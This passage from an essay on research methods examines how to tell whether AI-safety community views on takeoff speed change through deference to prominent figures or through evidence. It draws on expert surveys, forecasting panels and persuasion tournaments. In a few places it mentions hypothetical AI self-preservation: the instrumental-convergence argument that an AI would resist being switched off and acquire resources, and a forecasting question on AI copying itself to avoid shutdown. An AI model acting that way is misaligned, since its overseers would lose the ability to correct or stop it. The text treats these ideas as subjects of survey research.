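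Dating an argument's first appearance is slow work. The LessWrong post *a genealogy of ai safety* assembled 323 dated events in the field's history from 2005 to June 2026, each with a source. Its author warns that the number of events in a period partly reflects how thoroughly that period was searched, and that the search covered recent years in more detail. A search for an argument's first appearance would have the same bias. It can establish that someone had stated the argument by a given date, but an older version may survive only in a memo or in someone's memory.

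The next step is to sort the mentions by whether they discuss one of the argument's premises, endorse the argument without examining it, or merely name it. This can change the results considerably. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score 3,536 papers on AI safety and AI ethics for how seriously each engaged with the other field. About 40 percent of the safety papers referred to ethics research, which a citation count would treat as considerable contact. But roughly 87 percent of those papers neither discussed the other field's positions in any depth nor connected its concerns with their own.

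For each of the 163 papers that discussed risks or safeguards, a second model recorded whether the paper endorsed, qualified, contested or simply described each one. It labelled 71 percent of these cases as endorsement, 26 percent as qualified acceptance and just over 1 percent as contesting. An analysis of takeoff arguments would therefore need a category for partial acceptance as well as categories for agreement and disagreement.

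Such labels are less reliable than they look. Researchers usually report agreement between two coders as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who agree on 80 percent of mentions, when chance would give 50 percent, have a kappa of 0.6. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, and their kappa with the model on engagement was at first only 0.48. Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its explanation and changed their own score if they found the explanation justified, which raised kappa to 0.68. The revised scores may be better, but 0.68 does not measure independent agreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check the endorsement and contestation labels against a human coder.

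Teplitskiy and colleagues point out a further weakness of labelling by outsiders. A source may have greatly influenced an author without the text showing it, so outsiders can mistake a real influence for a passing mention. A takeoff study could limit both problems by having two people code each mention separately, with names and dates removed, and by asking a sample of the writers what they had meant.

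With the mentions sorted, one could compare the two years before a prominent author repeated the argument with the two years after. Suppose there were 40 mentions before, of which 16 engaged with the argument, 8 endorsed it without examining it and 16 only named it, and 200 mentions after. If the prominent author had only brought in more readers of the same kind, the proportions should stay the same, with 80 mentions engaging with the argument, 40 endorsing it unexamined and 80 only naming it. If 110 were unexamined endorsements, deference would be a more likely explanation.

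After a famous author restates an argument, the share of citations that engage with it may fall because readers defer to the author, or because the new readers know less about the subject and have less to say. Fame could also raise that share by making people read more closely. The conclusions of the readers who engage are more revealing. If half of them rejected a premise when an unknown author stated it, but only a fifth did after a famous author restated it in the same terms, something other than the wording changed their judgement. That could be the famous author's name or new evidence about AI that arrived in the meantime. Comparisons with similar arguments that no prominent author took up would help distinguish the two.

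Any rise in mentions after a prominent author endorses an argument should also be compared with the earlier trend. If mentions had already been doubling every year, from 10 to 20 to 40, then 80 in the following year would not be evidence that the endorsement had an effect. Prominent authors often repeat an argument because it is already catching on. They may also improve it, in which case coders would have to compare the two versions premise by premise before attributing the rise to the author's prestige.

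Even a careful version of this analysis would miss everyone who read the argument and never wrote about it.

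## Repeated surveys: did people change their minds, or did the people change?

With a survey, researchers can reach people who never write about AI and ask them directly for a probability. To measure change, they have to ask at least twice, and the result depends on whom they ask the second time.

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people each time. In a repeated cross-section, they question a new sample from the same population. Repeated cross-sections are easier to run because nobody has to track respondents for years, but they show only how a group's average has changed.

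### How opinion can shift without anyone updating

Suppose a community has 100 members and 40 of them expect a slow takeoff. Then 100 newcomers join, 80 of whom expect one. Now 120 of the 200 members expect a slow takeoff, so the share has risen from 40 to 60 percent without anyone changing their mind. Two cross-sectional surveys would show a shift of 20 points, while a panel survey of the original members would show none.

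If nobody leaves, the change has two parts:

change in average = (share of original members × change in their view) + (share of newcomers × gap between the newcomers' view and the original members' starting view)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 40, or 20 points. The two parts can also cancel out. If 20 more of the original members had come to expect slow takeoff, and only 20 of the newcomers expected it, support would be 80 out of 200. That is still 40 percent, so two cross-sections would not show that a fifth of the original members had updated.

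AI safety has grown fast enough for newcomers to shift a survey's average. Its organisations nearly tripled their staff between 2022 and 2025, so at least 64 percent of the 2025 staff had joined during that period. If the new staff differed from the earlier staff by 30 points on some question, the average would have moved by 19 points even if nobody had changed their mind. Some of the new staff had probably been arguing on the forums for years before they were hired, so the share who were new to the community is likely smaller.

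Panels have their own faults. The handbook chapter *Longitudinal Surveys* (2015) describes panels as better at identifying causes than a single cross-section, but it also covers panel conditioning, in which taking part changes the respondents. Someone who has to state a probability of fast takeoff every month may start reading about it. People also drop out, and if those who expect a fast takeoff leave first, the average of the remaining members will drift. Comparing each person's answer with their own earlier one removes this drift but provides no information about the people who left. A panel of long-standing members also can't show what newcomers think or whose writing brought them in, so a good study would add new recruits in each round.

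### What machine-learning authors expected in 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has put nearly the same questions to machine-learning researchers three times. Each time it wrote to people who had recently published in leading venues, which makes the series a repeated cross-section. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares 738 responses from 2022 and 2,778 from October 2023 with the 2016 results. About one in six of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied. Few respondents probably belong to the AI safety community, since only 7.6 percent said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

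The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Further questions were about what would follow if high-level machine intelligence existed.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that AI can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
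| Year with a 50% chance that AI can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance that technology improves dramatically faster within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Median chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of it | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

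The date by which AI was expected to be able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year. Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both of the later surveys, including folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

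The large shift could reflect a change in who was surveyed, because the 2022 survey covered two conferences and the 2023 survey added four more venues. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the whole sample, so the new venues don't explain the shift. Turnover at the original two might explain some of it, but probably not all. Suppose the continuing authors still expected 2060. If newcomers made up half of the 2023 sample, they would have had to expect 2034 on average to bring the overall date down to 2047. If they made up a third, they would have had to expect 2021, which had already passed. These figures are approximate because AI Impacts averages probability curves, not dates, but many of the continuing authors very likely changed their minds.

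Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and large numbers of researchers signed two public letters warning about AI, so respondents had both new evidence and famous people to respond to. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share who gave it at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. If the signatories' standing had swayed respondents, one would expect these estimates to have risen. The drop suggests that machine-learning authors were reacting more to what the new systems could do than to who was worried about them. The evidence is modest, since the estimates might have fallen further without the letters. Machine-learning authors may also be less impressed by the signatories than people in AI safety are.

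Views about an intelligence explosion are closer to the dispute over takeoff. Some respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in all three surveys was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct, but respondents disagreed widely. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 29 percent of the 299 people who answered thought the argument likely to be right, 24 percent gave it about an even chance, and 47 percent thought it unlikely.

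None of these questions covers Christiano's test, which is whether weaker AI will transform the economy first. An author who expects vastly superhuman AI to come decades after high-level machine intelligence might still expect high-level machine intelligence to arrive suddenly.

### How much depends on the wording

AI Impacts also varied the wording at random. Half of the respondents named the year by which AI would have a given chance of being able to do every task, and the rest gave the chance for a given year. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years. This gap is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys, so switching wordings between surveys could create or hide a change of that size. AI Impacts avoided this by using both wordings each time. Even the second group expected high-level machine intelligence sooner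 than the combined sample had in 2022.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks pushed the predicted date back by about 70 years. This is odd, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and Grace and colleagues could not say what caused the difference. A researcher who compared a survey about occupations with an earlier one about tasks would see a large apparent change of opinion even if nobody had changed their mind.

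O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to surveys that ask experts for the probability of extinction. They think such questions hide how uncertain and varied experts' concerns are, and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their own survey, in the summer of 2024, drew 4,260 usable responses from people who had published AI papers. It included an open question about the one thing that worried them most about AI, and only 3 percent named existential risk. In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, had given at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The two results are compatible, because someone can think extinction 10 percent likely and still worry more about criminals using AI next year. But anyone who mistook the two surveys for rounds of the same one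 would see a collapse in concern.

### Surveys of the community itself

Surveys of people in AI safety have been much smaller, and a single round cannot show change. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees beforehand. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. The median respondent gave even odds that by 2033 AI could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

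Respondents agreed most clearly on priorities. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more resources to go to preventing AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power. Opinion leaned very slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by a misaligned AI, the field's traditional concern, mainly because of respondents with longer timelines.

A critic replied online that the organisers had partly created this agreement themselves. He argued that they had invited people who already shared a broad outlook, asked them to read memos by some of the group's most central figures, then polled them and reported that the field's leaders agreed. Several of the memos, he said, promoted work on AI-enabled takeover. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

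One of the organisers accepted that the event selected for certain beliefs but doubted that the memos had much influence. He said that the team had recommended particular memos at first but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and that memos about people in power misusing AI did well while some of the recommended ones did not. He also thought many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos, though he did not have the full data.

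The votes don't settle the matter, because attendees may have voted for a memo based on who wrote it. The timing of the survey answers could settle it. If people who answered before the memos were available were as keen on the new priority as those who answered afterwards, the memos cannot explain much of the agreement. Early respondents may differ from late ones in other ways, so it would be better to choose at random who receives the survey before the reading list. Neither comparison would rule out that attendees had picked up the priority from the same central figures months earlier, in which case their 59 answers would reflect far fewer independent opinions.

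People in the field also misjudge what their colleagues believe. AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through LessWrong. Respondents rated their agreement with statements and then predicted how the community would rate them (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years, but they thought that most of their colleagues did. They made a similar mistake about whether the community saw safety research as incompatible with making AI more capable. But they were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising.

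If these researchers had adopted what they took to be the majority view on timelines, most of them would have expected AGI within five years. Most did not, which counts against simple deference to the community as a whole, but they could still have been following particular people. They may have misjudged the majority view because a well-known person's dramatic forecast gets more discussion than the longer timelines of a hundred quieter colleagues. A newcomer who defers to the apparent consensus could therefore adopt a view that most of the field rejects.

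Only about 40 percent of AE Studio's respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more. A similar survey two or three years later would mostly reach different people. Without matching individuals across the two surveys, nobody could tell whether answers had shifted because newcomers had arrived or because people had changed their minds.

In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, compared a small panel of researchers with users of the EA Forum. According to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, 14 researchers privately rated 14 statements from strong disagreement (−5) to strong agreement (+5). Forum users then cast 1,444 votes on the same statements and one more. The two groups disagreed most about whether extra work on preventing extreme suffering caused by AI was more important than extra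 work on existential risk. The researchers leaned towards yes, at +1.2, and the forum users towards no, at −1.2. Forum users were also more confident that deceptive AIs could hide from tools that inspect their inner workings. Among forum users, 84 percent agreed, while the researchers averaged only +0.4.

This doesn't prove that forum users ignore experts. Voters knew that a panel including the blogger Scott Alexander had already answered, but CaML was saving the comparison for a later report. The panel was also unusual. A commenter counted about five of the 14 members as mainly researchers on animal welfare or AI minds, and said that nobody would describe close to half of core alignment researchers that way. When CaML invited voters to point out ambiguous questions, one replied that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on what the terms meant. With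 modest changes, the format could test for deference. If the organisers showed the researchers' average to a random half of voters before they voted, any difference between the halves would be due to seeing that average.

### A panel that records reasons

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run roughly monthly since June 2025, comes much closer to what is needed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first continuous panel of AI experts, although two earlier teams had matched some respondents' answers to the ones they gave AI Impacts in 2016. The first three rounds included 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts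 Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth round, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026.

Each round has five or six questions. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part, and the organisers award prizes for accurate forecasts. Some questions resolve within months and others after decades, so researchers will eventually be able to check whether the experts who changed their long-range forecasts made accurate short-range ones. Dropout was heaviest at the start. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second rounds, but by only 4 percent between the second and third.

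In spring 2026 the organisers repeated a question from the first round, which asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About a quarter of participants moved by more than a point, 15 percent up and 11 percent down. Two cross-sections would have shown the slight rise in the average but not these larger individual changes in both directions.

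Respondents also explain each forecast in writing, and the first three rounds produced 1.7 million words. A researcher could compare what someone wrote before and after a large change in their forecast, and look for a new fact, a new argument or a reference to another person's opinion. But the best explanations also win prizes, so a panelist who moved because Christiano had moved has a reason to write something more impressive. The other prizes reward accuracy, which gives panelists an incentive to report their all-things-considered beliefs, and there is no separate record of their independent impressions.

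One LEAP question shows how easily a survey can mix up people's beliefs about AI with their predictions about other people. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists to predict which description the panel would choose that year. The organisers first presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these are different quantities. Someone who is sure that progress will be rapid could still give that description a low number if she expects the other panelists not to recognise it. The organisers corrected their wording but maintained that the main findings stood.

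Conditional questions can help explain why a forecast changes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that, in the ninth round, experts estimated the chance that by 2100 an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median was 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10 percent if it was rapid. If the organisers repeat the question and an expert's overall estimate rises while both conditional estimates stay the same, the expert must have come to expect faster progress. If the conditional estimates rise, the expert has come to think that the same progress is more dangerous. The organisers could do the same for takeoff by asking how abruptly AI would advance if human-level systems arrived in 2030 or in 2045.

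### Using outsiders as a comparison group

A panel can establish that people in AI safety changed their minds, but not why. For that, it helps to follow similar people outside the community over the same period. Evidence that everyone can see, such as a striking new AI model, should move both groups. An endorsement that circulates mainly inside the community should move only one. The estimate is a subtraction:

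effect specific to the community = change inside the community − change outside it

Suppose community members raise their average probability of a slow takeoff from 40 to 60 percent, while a panel of outside machine-learning researchers goes from 30 to 40. The outsiders' 10-point rise is an estimate of the effect of public evidence, which leaves 10 of the community's 20 points to be explained by something inside the community. The groups don't have to start at the same probability, because the method compares changes.

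The comparison assumes that both groups would have moved by the same amount without the endorsement, so the result depends on which outsiders are chosen. In LEAP, the experts' average rose by 0.20 on the scale of technological impact, the public's by 0.07 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The experts therefore rose 0.13 more than the public, which might look like the influence of respected colleagues, but 0.19 less than the superforecasters. The public probably paid less attention to AI over those nine months, so it is a poor guide to how much the evidence should have moved someone who follows the subject closely. The best check is whether the two groups moved together in earlier periods with no important endorsement, which would make the comparison more believable.

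Two groups that start from different beliefs can shift by different amounts even when they see the same evidence and weigh it equally well. Evidence that doubles the odds of a claim moves someone at 50 percent to 67 percent, but someone at 90 percent only to 95. The 12-point difference between those shifts could be mistaken for an effect of prestige. Comparing the factor by which each person's odds changed avoids this error, since the factor is two in both cases. This matters for any comparison between AI safety and other fields, because the groups may start from different beliefs. Summit attendees gave even odds of AGI by 2033, whereas LEAP's experts, using a different definition a few months later, gave a median date of 2050.

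The endorsement must also stay largely inside the community. Christiano's 2018 forum post probably met this condition, because few machine-learning researchers read the forums, but his November 2026 interview was available to anyone. If an endorsement also changes outsiders' views, the subtraction removes part of its effect and makes prestige look weaker than it was. People in AI safety may also have evidence that outsiders lack, from unreleased models or private conversations with company staff. They would then have good reasons to change their views more than outsiders do, and prestige would look stronger than it was.

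People also move between groups. A machine-learning researcher convinced by the arguments may take a job in AI safety, which moves a persuaded person from the outside group to the inside group. Both groups' averages could then shift without any further change of mind. Researchers should therefore assign people to a group at the start and keep them in it. LEAP could provide both groups at once. Murphy and colleagues recorded which experts had ties to effective altruism, defined broadly to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, and 28 percent of respondents qualified, which would be about 95 of the 339. They did this to correct for that group's overrepresentation, but they could also use the label to compare how the two groups' forecasts changed after a particular event.

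The hardest problem is that outsiders mostly saw neither Christiano's endorsement nor his argument. The method can separate the effect of public evidence from the effect of what only the community saw, but it can't separate the effect of the argument from that of the endorsement. Isolating prestige would require an endorsement that came with either no new argument or an argument outsiders had already read.

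The AI Impacts surveys provide part of such a comparison for takeoff. From 2016 to 2023, while slow takeoff was gaining ground in AI safety, machine-learning authors kept giving a median chance of 10 percent to vastly superhuman AI within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Strong public evidence for a gradual takeoff might have lowered that figure, but it had little room to fall, and most of these authors had not thought hard about the question. People in AI safety who gave up on an abrupt jump were also moving towards what machine-learning authors already believed, and some of the field's newcomers came from machine learning and may have brought that belief with them. Choosing between these possibilities would require answers from the AI safety community to the same question in the same years, with a record of who had joined in between.

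## Asking people whom they follow and what changed their minds

Researchers can also study deference by asking people about it directly. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 91 EA Forum and LessWrong users. Respondents ranked the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. They could also name themselves, which Clarke counted as an "inside view", meaning an independent impression.

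### Whom forum users named

Inside views and Ajeya Cotra were the two most common answers, each mentioned at least twice as often as any of the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each mentioned at least about twice as often as anyone below them.

Clarke also tried a weighted score, with three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Ten first places and 30 third places would both score 30, whereas a simple count would give 10 and 30. The order changed a little, but the same names stayed at the top, so their lead did not come only from third-place mentions.

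Clarke then grouped sources whose views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and "Bioanchors", Cotra's forecasting report, formed an Open Philanthropy cluster. Yudkowsky and MIRI formed another, and Kokotajlo was in a cluster of his own. A person who follows Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano therefore has fewer than three independent opinions. If the errors in their forecasts had a correlation of 0.6, for example, the three forecasts would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

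Before the results came in, Clarke suspected that most of the community's timelines came from the same ten or so people. The answers were more varied than Clarke expected, but some of the less popular sources may follow the popular ones. Suppose 30 respondents name Cotra and 20 others name forecasters who took their dates mainly from her. A tally would show 30 followers for her, although 50 people's timelines depend on hers.

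Anyone who saw the forum post advertising the survey could answer it. Clarke warns that the respondents probably don't represent forum users, let alone everyone whose decisions depend on timelines. A ranking also doesn't show how much weight people give each source. Suppose two people would each guess 2060 on their own, Cotra says 2040, and both rank themselves first and Cotra second. If one gives her 10 percent of the weight and the other 45 percent, their estimates become 2058 and 2051.

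Respondents did not say why they chose their sources. Cotra had published a long, detailed forecast, which is a good reason to rely on her whatever her standing. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, and AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers both got less weight than Clarke expected. Respondents may have been drawn to well-known individuals, but they could also have had sound reasons to distrust the combined forecasts. Clarke thought they did, noting that many of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave inconsistent answers and that forecasting is not those researchers' job.

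### Why people misjudge their own independence

More respondents named themselves than Clarke expected, perhaps because it is "cool to say you have inside views". Anonymity may not remove this bias. One commenter pointed out that people may not want to admit even to themselves that they have no view of their own, and suggested describing the results as showing whom respondents claim to defer to.

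The line between examining an argument and deferring to its author is also vague, as Clarke acknowledged. Two people could do the same thinking and give different answers about deference. Suppose both read a summary of Cotra's report, change one assumption they doubt and arrive at 2045. One might call this an inside view because she chose the assumption herself, while the other might name Cotra as the person she deferred to because the rest of the calculation is Cotra's.

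One respondent later wrote that they could not remember whether they had answered "inside view", but that it sounded like something they might have done. They wrote that at the time they really had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and intuitions that owed at least as much to "hanging around a group of people and picking up their beliefs" as to evaluating evidence. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had strongly influenced their view, although they would have given both forecasts less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time. Asking this person to set aside other people's opinions would not have worked, because they no longer knew which of their intuitions came from other people.

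These biases mostly make people look more independent than they are. But someone who has worked through Cotra's whole model and agrees with it may modestly answer "Cotra", and so look less independent than they are. The number of inside views people report is therefore a poor measure of independence, though it is probably too high more often than too low.

### Rejecting a conclusion without having met the argument

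People can also hold a view on AI risk without having met the main arguments about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics and 9 percent AI safety researchers. Field asked how well they knew instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. For example, an AI told to design a better battery can't finish if people switch it off, and it would get further with more computers. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, and so would an AI with almost any other goal.

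Field's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, and 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Those who knew it well or fairly well were less likely to expect future AIs to be tools without goals of their own (29 percent, compared with 41 percent of the rest).

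Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence is fairly weak, because the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. Finally, 51 percent of respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some had evidently met the idea of instrumental convergence, or thought of it themselves, without knowing the term.

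Even so, the survey shows why a list of who believes what is weak evidence of how people have responded to arguments. Suppose two researchers both give a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. One has studied the instrumental convergence argument and thinks it fails for systems trained on human writing, while the other has never come across it. The first researcher's 2 percent is some evidence against the argument. The second hasn't updated on it, and may be relying on other evidence, a general distrust of dramatic predictions or the opinions of colleagues. Someone who expects a catastrophe because people they admire do, and who couldn't explain why an AI would resist being switched off, hasn't updated on the argument either.

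Field also tested whether reading an argument changed people's minds. Respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading a randomly assigned passage. Its author was the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy, or Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described a vivid near-future scenario. A baseline group instead read a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. Concern about AI rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

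Field reads this as a sign that people hold firm worldviews and may be defensive about them. But only 87 respondents got past the reading, or about 22 per passage if they were evenly spread. If people's changes had a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale, the difference between two passages would have to be about 0.6 points to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Respondents liked Russell's passage best, but each passage had a different author and a different argument, so we can't tell which they were responding to.

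Some of the people whose probabilities didn't change had thought about what they read. One objected that the passage extrapolated from a graph without considering that progress might level off. Someone who finds a flaw in an argument and keeps the same probability has responded to the argument, but their before-and-after score would be the same as if they had skimmed it and kept that probability.

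### Paying people to persuade one another

The Forecasting Research Institute gave participants far more time to persuade each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the four-stage process rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Teams competed for prize money, and the organizers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce agreement (Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*).

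In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The researchers find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for support for their existing views when they will never be embarrassed by being wrong. Consistent with the second explanation, the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. However, someone who sincerely thought the danger was decades away would also make extreme forecasts only for the distant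 future.

Critics offered a simpler explanation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, recounts Scott Alexander's suggestion that many participants had never really encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them. The institute had already run a smaller project on AI risk alone in April and May 2023, before Alexander wrote this, with 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff recommended some of the worried participants.

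The sceptics began by reading Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants were paid for up to ten hours a week. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for events that would change their minds. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other group used.

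The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, but the reasons participants gave suggest that little of this drop came from persuasion. Six worried participants lowered their estimates. Three credited governments' and the public's response to AI that spring, one did not explain, and another had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive. The sixth cited how often other species had died out after humans arrived, which was the only reason of the kind the two sides had been debating.

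One of the three participants who credited outside events had cut an estimate from 60 percent to 30, partly because most of the field's leading figures had signed a public statement warning of the risk. The participant became less worried because the warning made a slowdown more likely. They were treating the statement as evidence about how society would respond, rather than adopting the signatories' opinion. A coder looking for prestige might wrongly count this as deference.

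### Resistance, or arguments already priced in?

People who don't change their minds after hearing a good argument may be resisting it, or they may have already taken it into account. For example, someone who has known about instrumental convergence for ten years should not become more worried on hearing about it again.

The 2023 project was likely to find little movement because of how the institute recruited the sceptics. All of them had taken part in the tournament and still put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent. Tournament participants had already had four months to be persuaded by arguments, and those who were persuaded were no longer eligible.

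Percentage points also make the sceptics look more rigid than they were. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can consistently see at most a one in ten chance of later raising it to 1 percent or more, because the average of their possible future estimates has to equal the present one. Odds give a fairer comparison. The worried group's median odds of catastrophe were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. The groups moved closer together than the percentages suggest, but the gap was still enormous.

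If people who know the arguments have already taken them into account, people hearing them for the first time should change their views most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, 89 people answered the same questions, including how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

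| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so having further to go does not explain why the newcomers moved more. But the results can't rule out that newcomers were more impressed by the speaker, since they heard his arguments and saw his standing at the same time. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report more concern after the talk. The audience had chosen to attend, only two of the ten self-described experts changed their estimates, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

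People may have already taken the arguments into account, which can explain why a debate changes few minds, but not why two groups that know the same arguments disagree so much. Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the gap to how far people trust long chains of theoretical reasoning. The sceptics generally didn't trust them, but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. One of the best tests that participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points only to about 21.5.

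Both groups also put the probability that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90 percent, but they disagreed about what would follow. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found something similar among experts on the economy, whose disagreements came mainly from what they thought highly capable AI would do and less from how soon they expected it.

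Superforecasters do seem to respond to results. In the tournament, they gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. By spring 2026, the superforecasters in the institute's LEAP panel gave a median date of 2028 for AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the panel's experts gave 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute). The tournament and LEAP had different panels, so the comparison does not show that the same people changed their minds, but it does count against the idea that superforecasters as a group don't change their views about AI.

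It is also unclear which side should have changed its view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-run risk a person predicted. Participants therefore could not have used these track records to decide which side to defer to.

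Participants in the 2023 project expected to respond more to their own side. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mainly take such a change as a sign of new evidence, but they could not rule out that people want to agree with those around them. Participants had barely moved after weeks of discussion with capable people on the other side, so if they defer, they probably do so selectively, and an expert's standing may count for little with people in a different group.

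### Questions worth asking

Asking "whom do you defer to?" leaves too much to the respondent's own idea of deference. A survey about takeoff speed could ask for more specific information:

1. What probability do you give to a fast takeoff? (Ask this before and after an event or a piece of reading.)
2. What would you say if you set aside what everyone else believes?
3. What changed your mind, where did you come across it, and what is the best objection to it?
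4. What would change your mind back, how likely is that to happen, and what would your probability then be?

People who give their earlier probability from memory may adjust it to fit what they think now, so the first answer has to come beforehand, as it did in a poll on the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Comparing the independent and overall probabilities gives a rough measure of deference:

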